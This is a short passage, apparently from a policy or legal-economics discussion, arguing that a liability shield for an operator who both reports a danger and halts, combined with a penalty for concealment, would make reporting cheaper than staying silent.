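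A better bargain would protect the operator only if it both reported the danger and halted. If doing so gave it a full defence against liability, it would bear only the $50 million cost of halting, the same as the cost of staying silent. Even a small penalty for concealment would then make reporting and halting cheaper.
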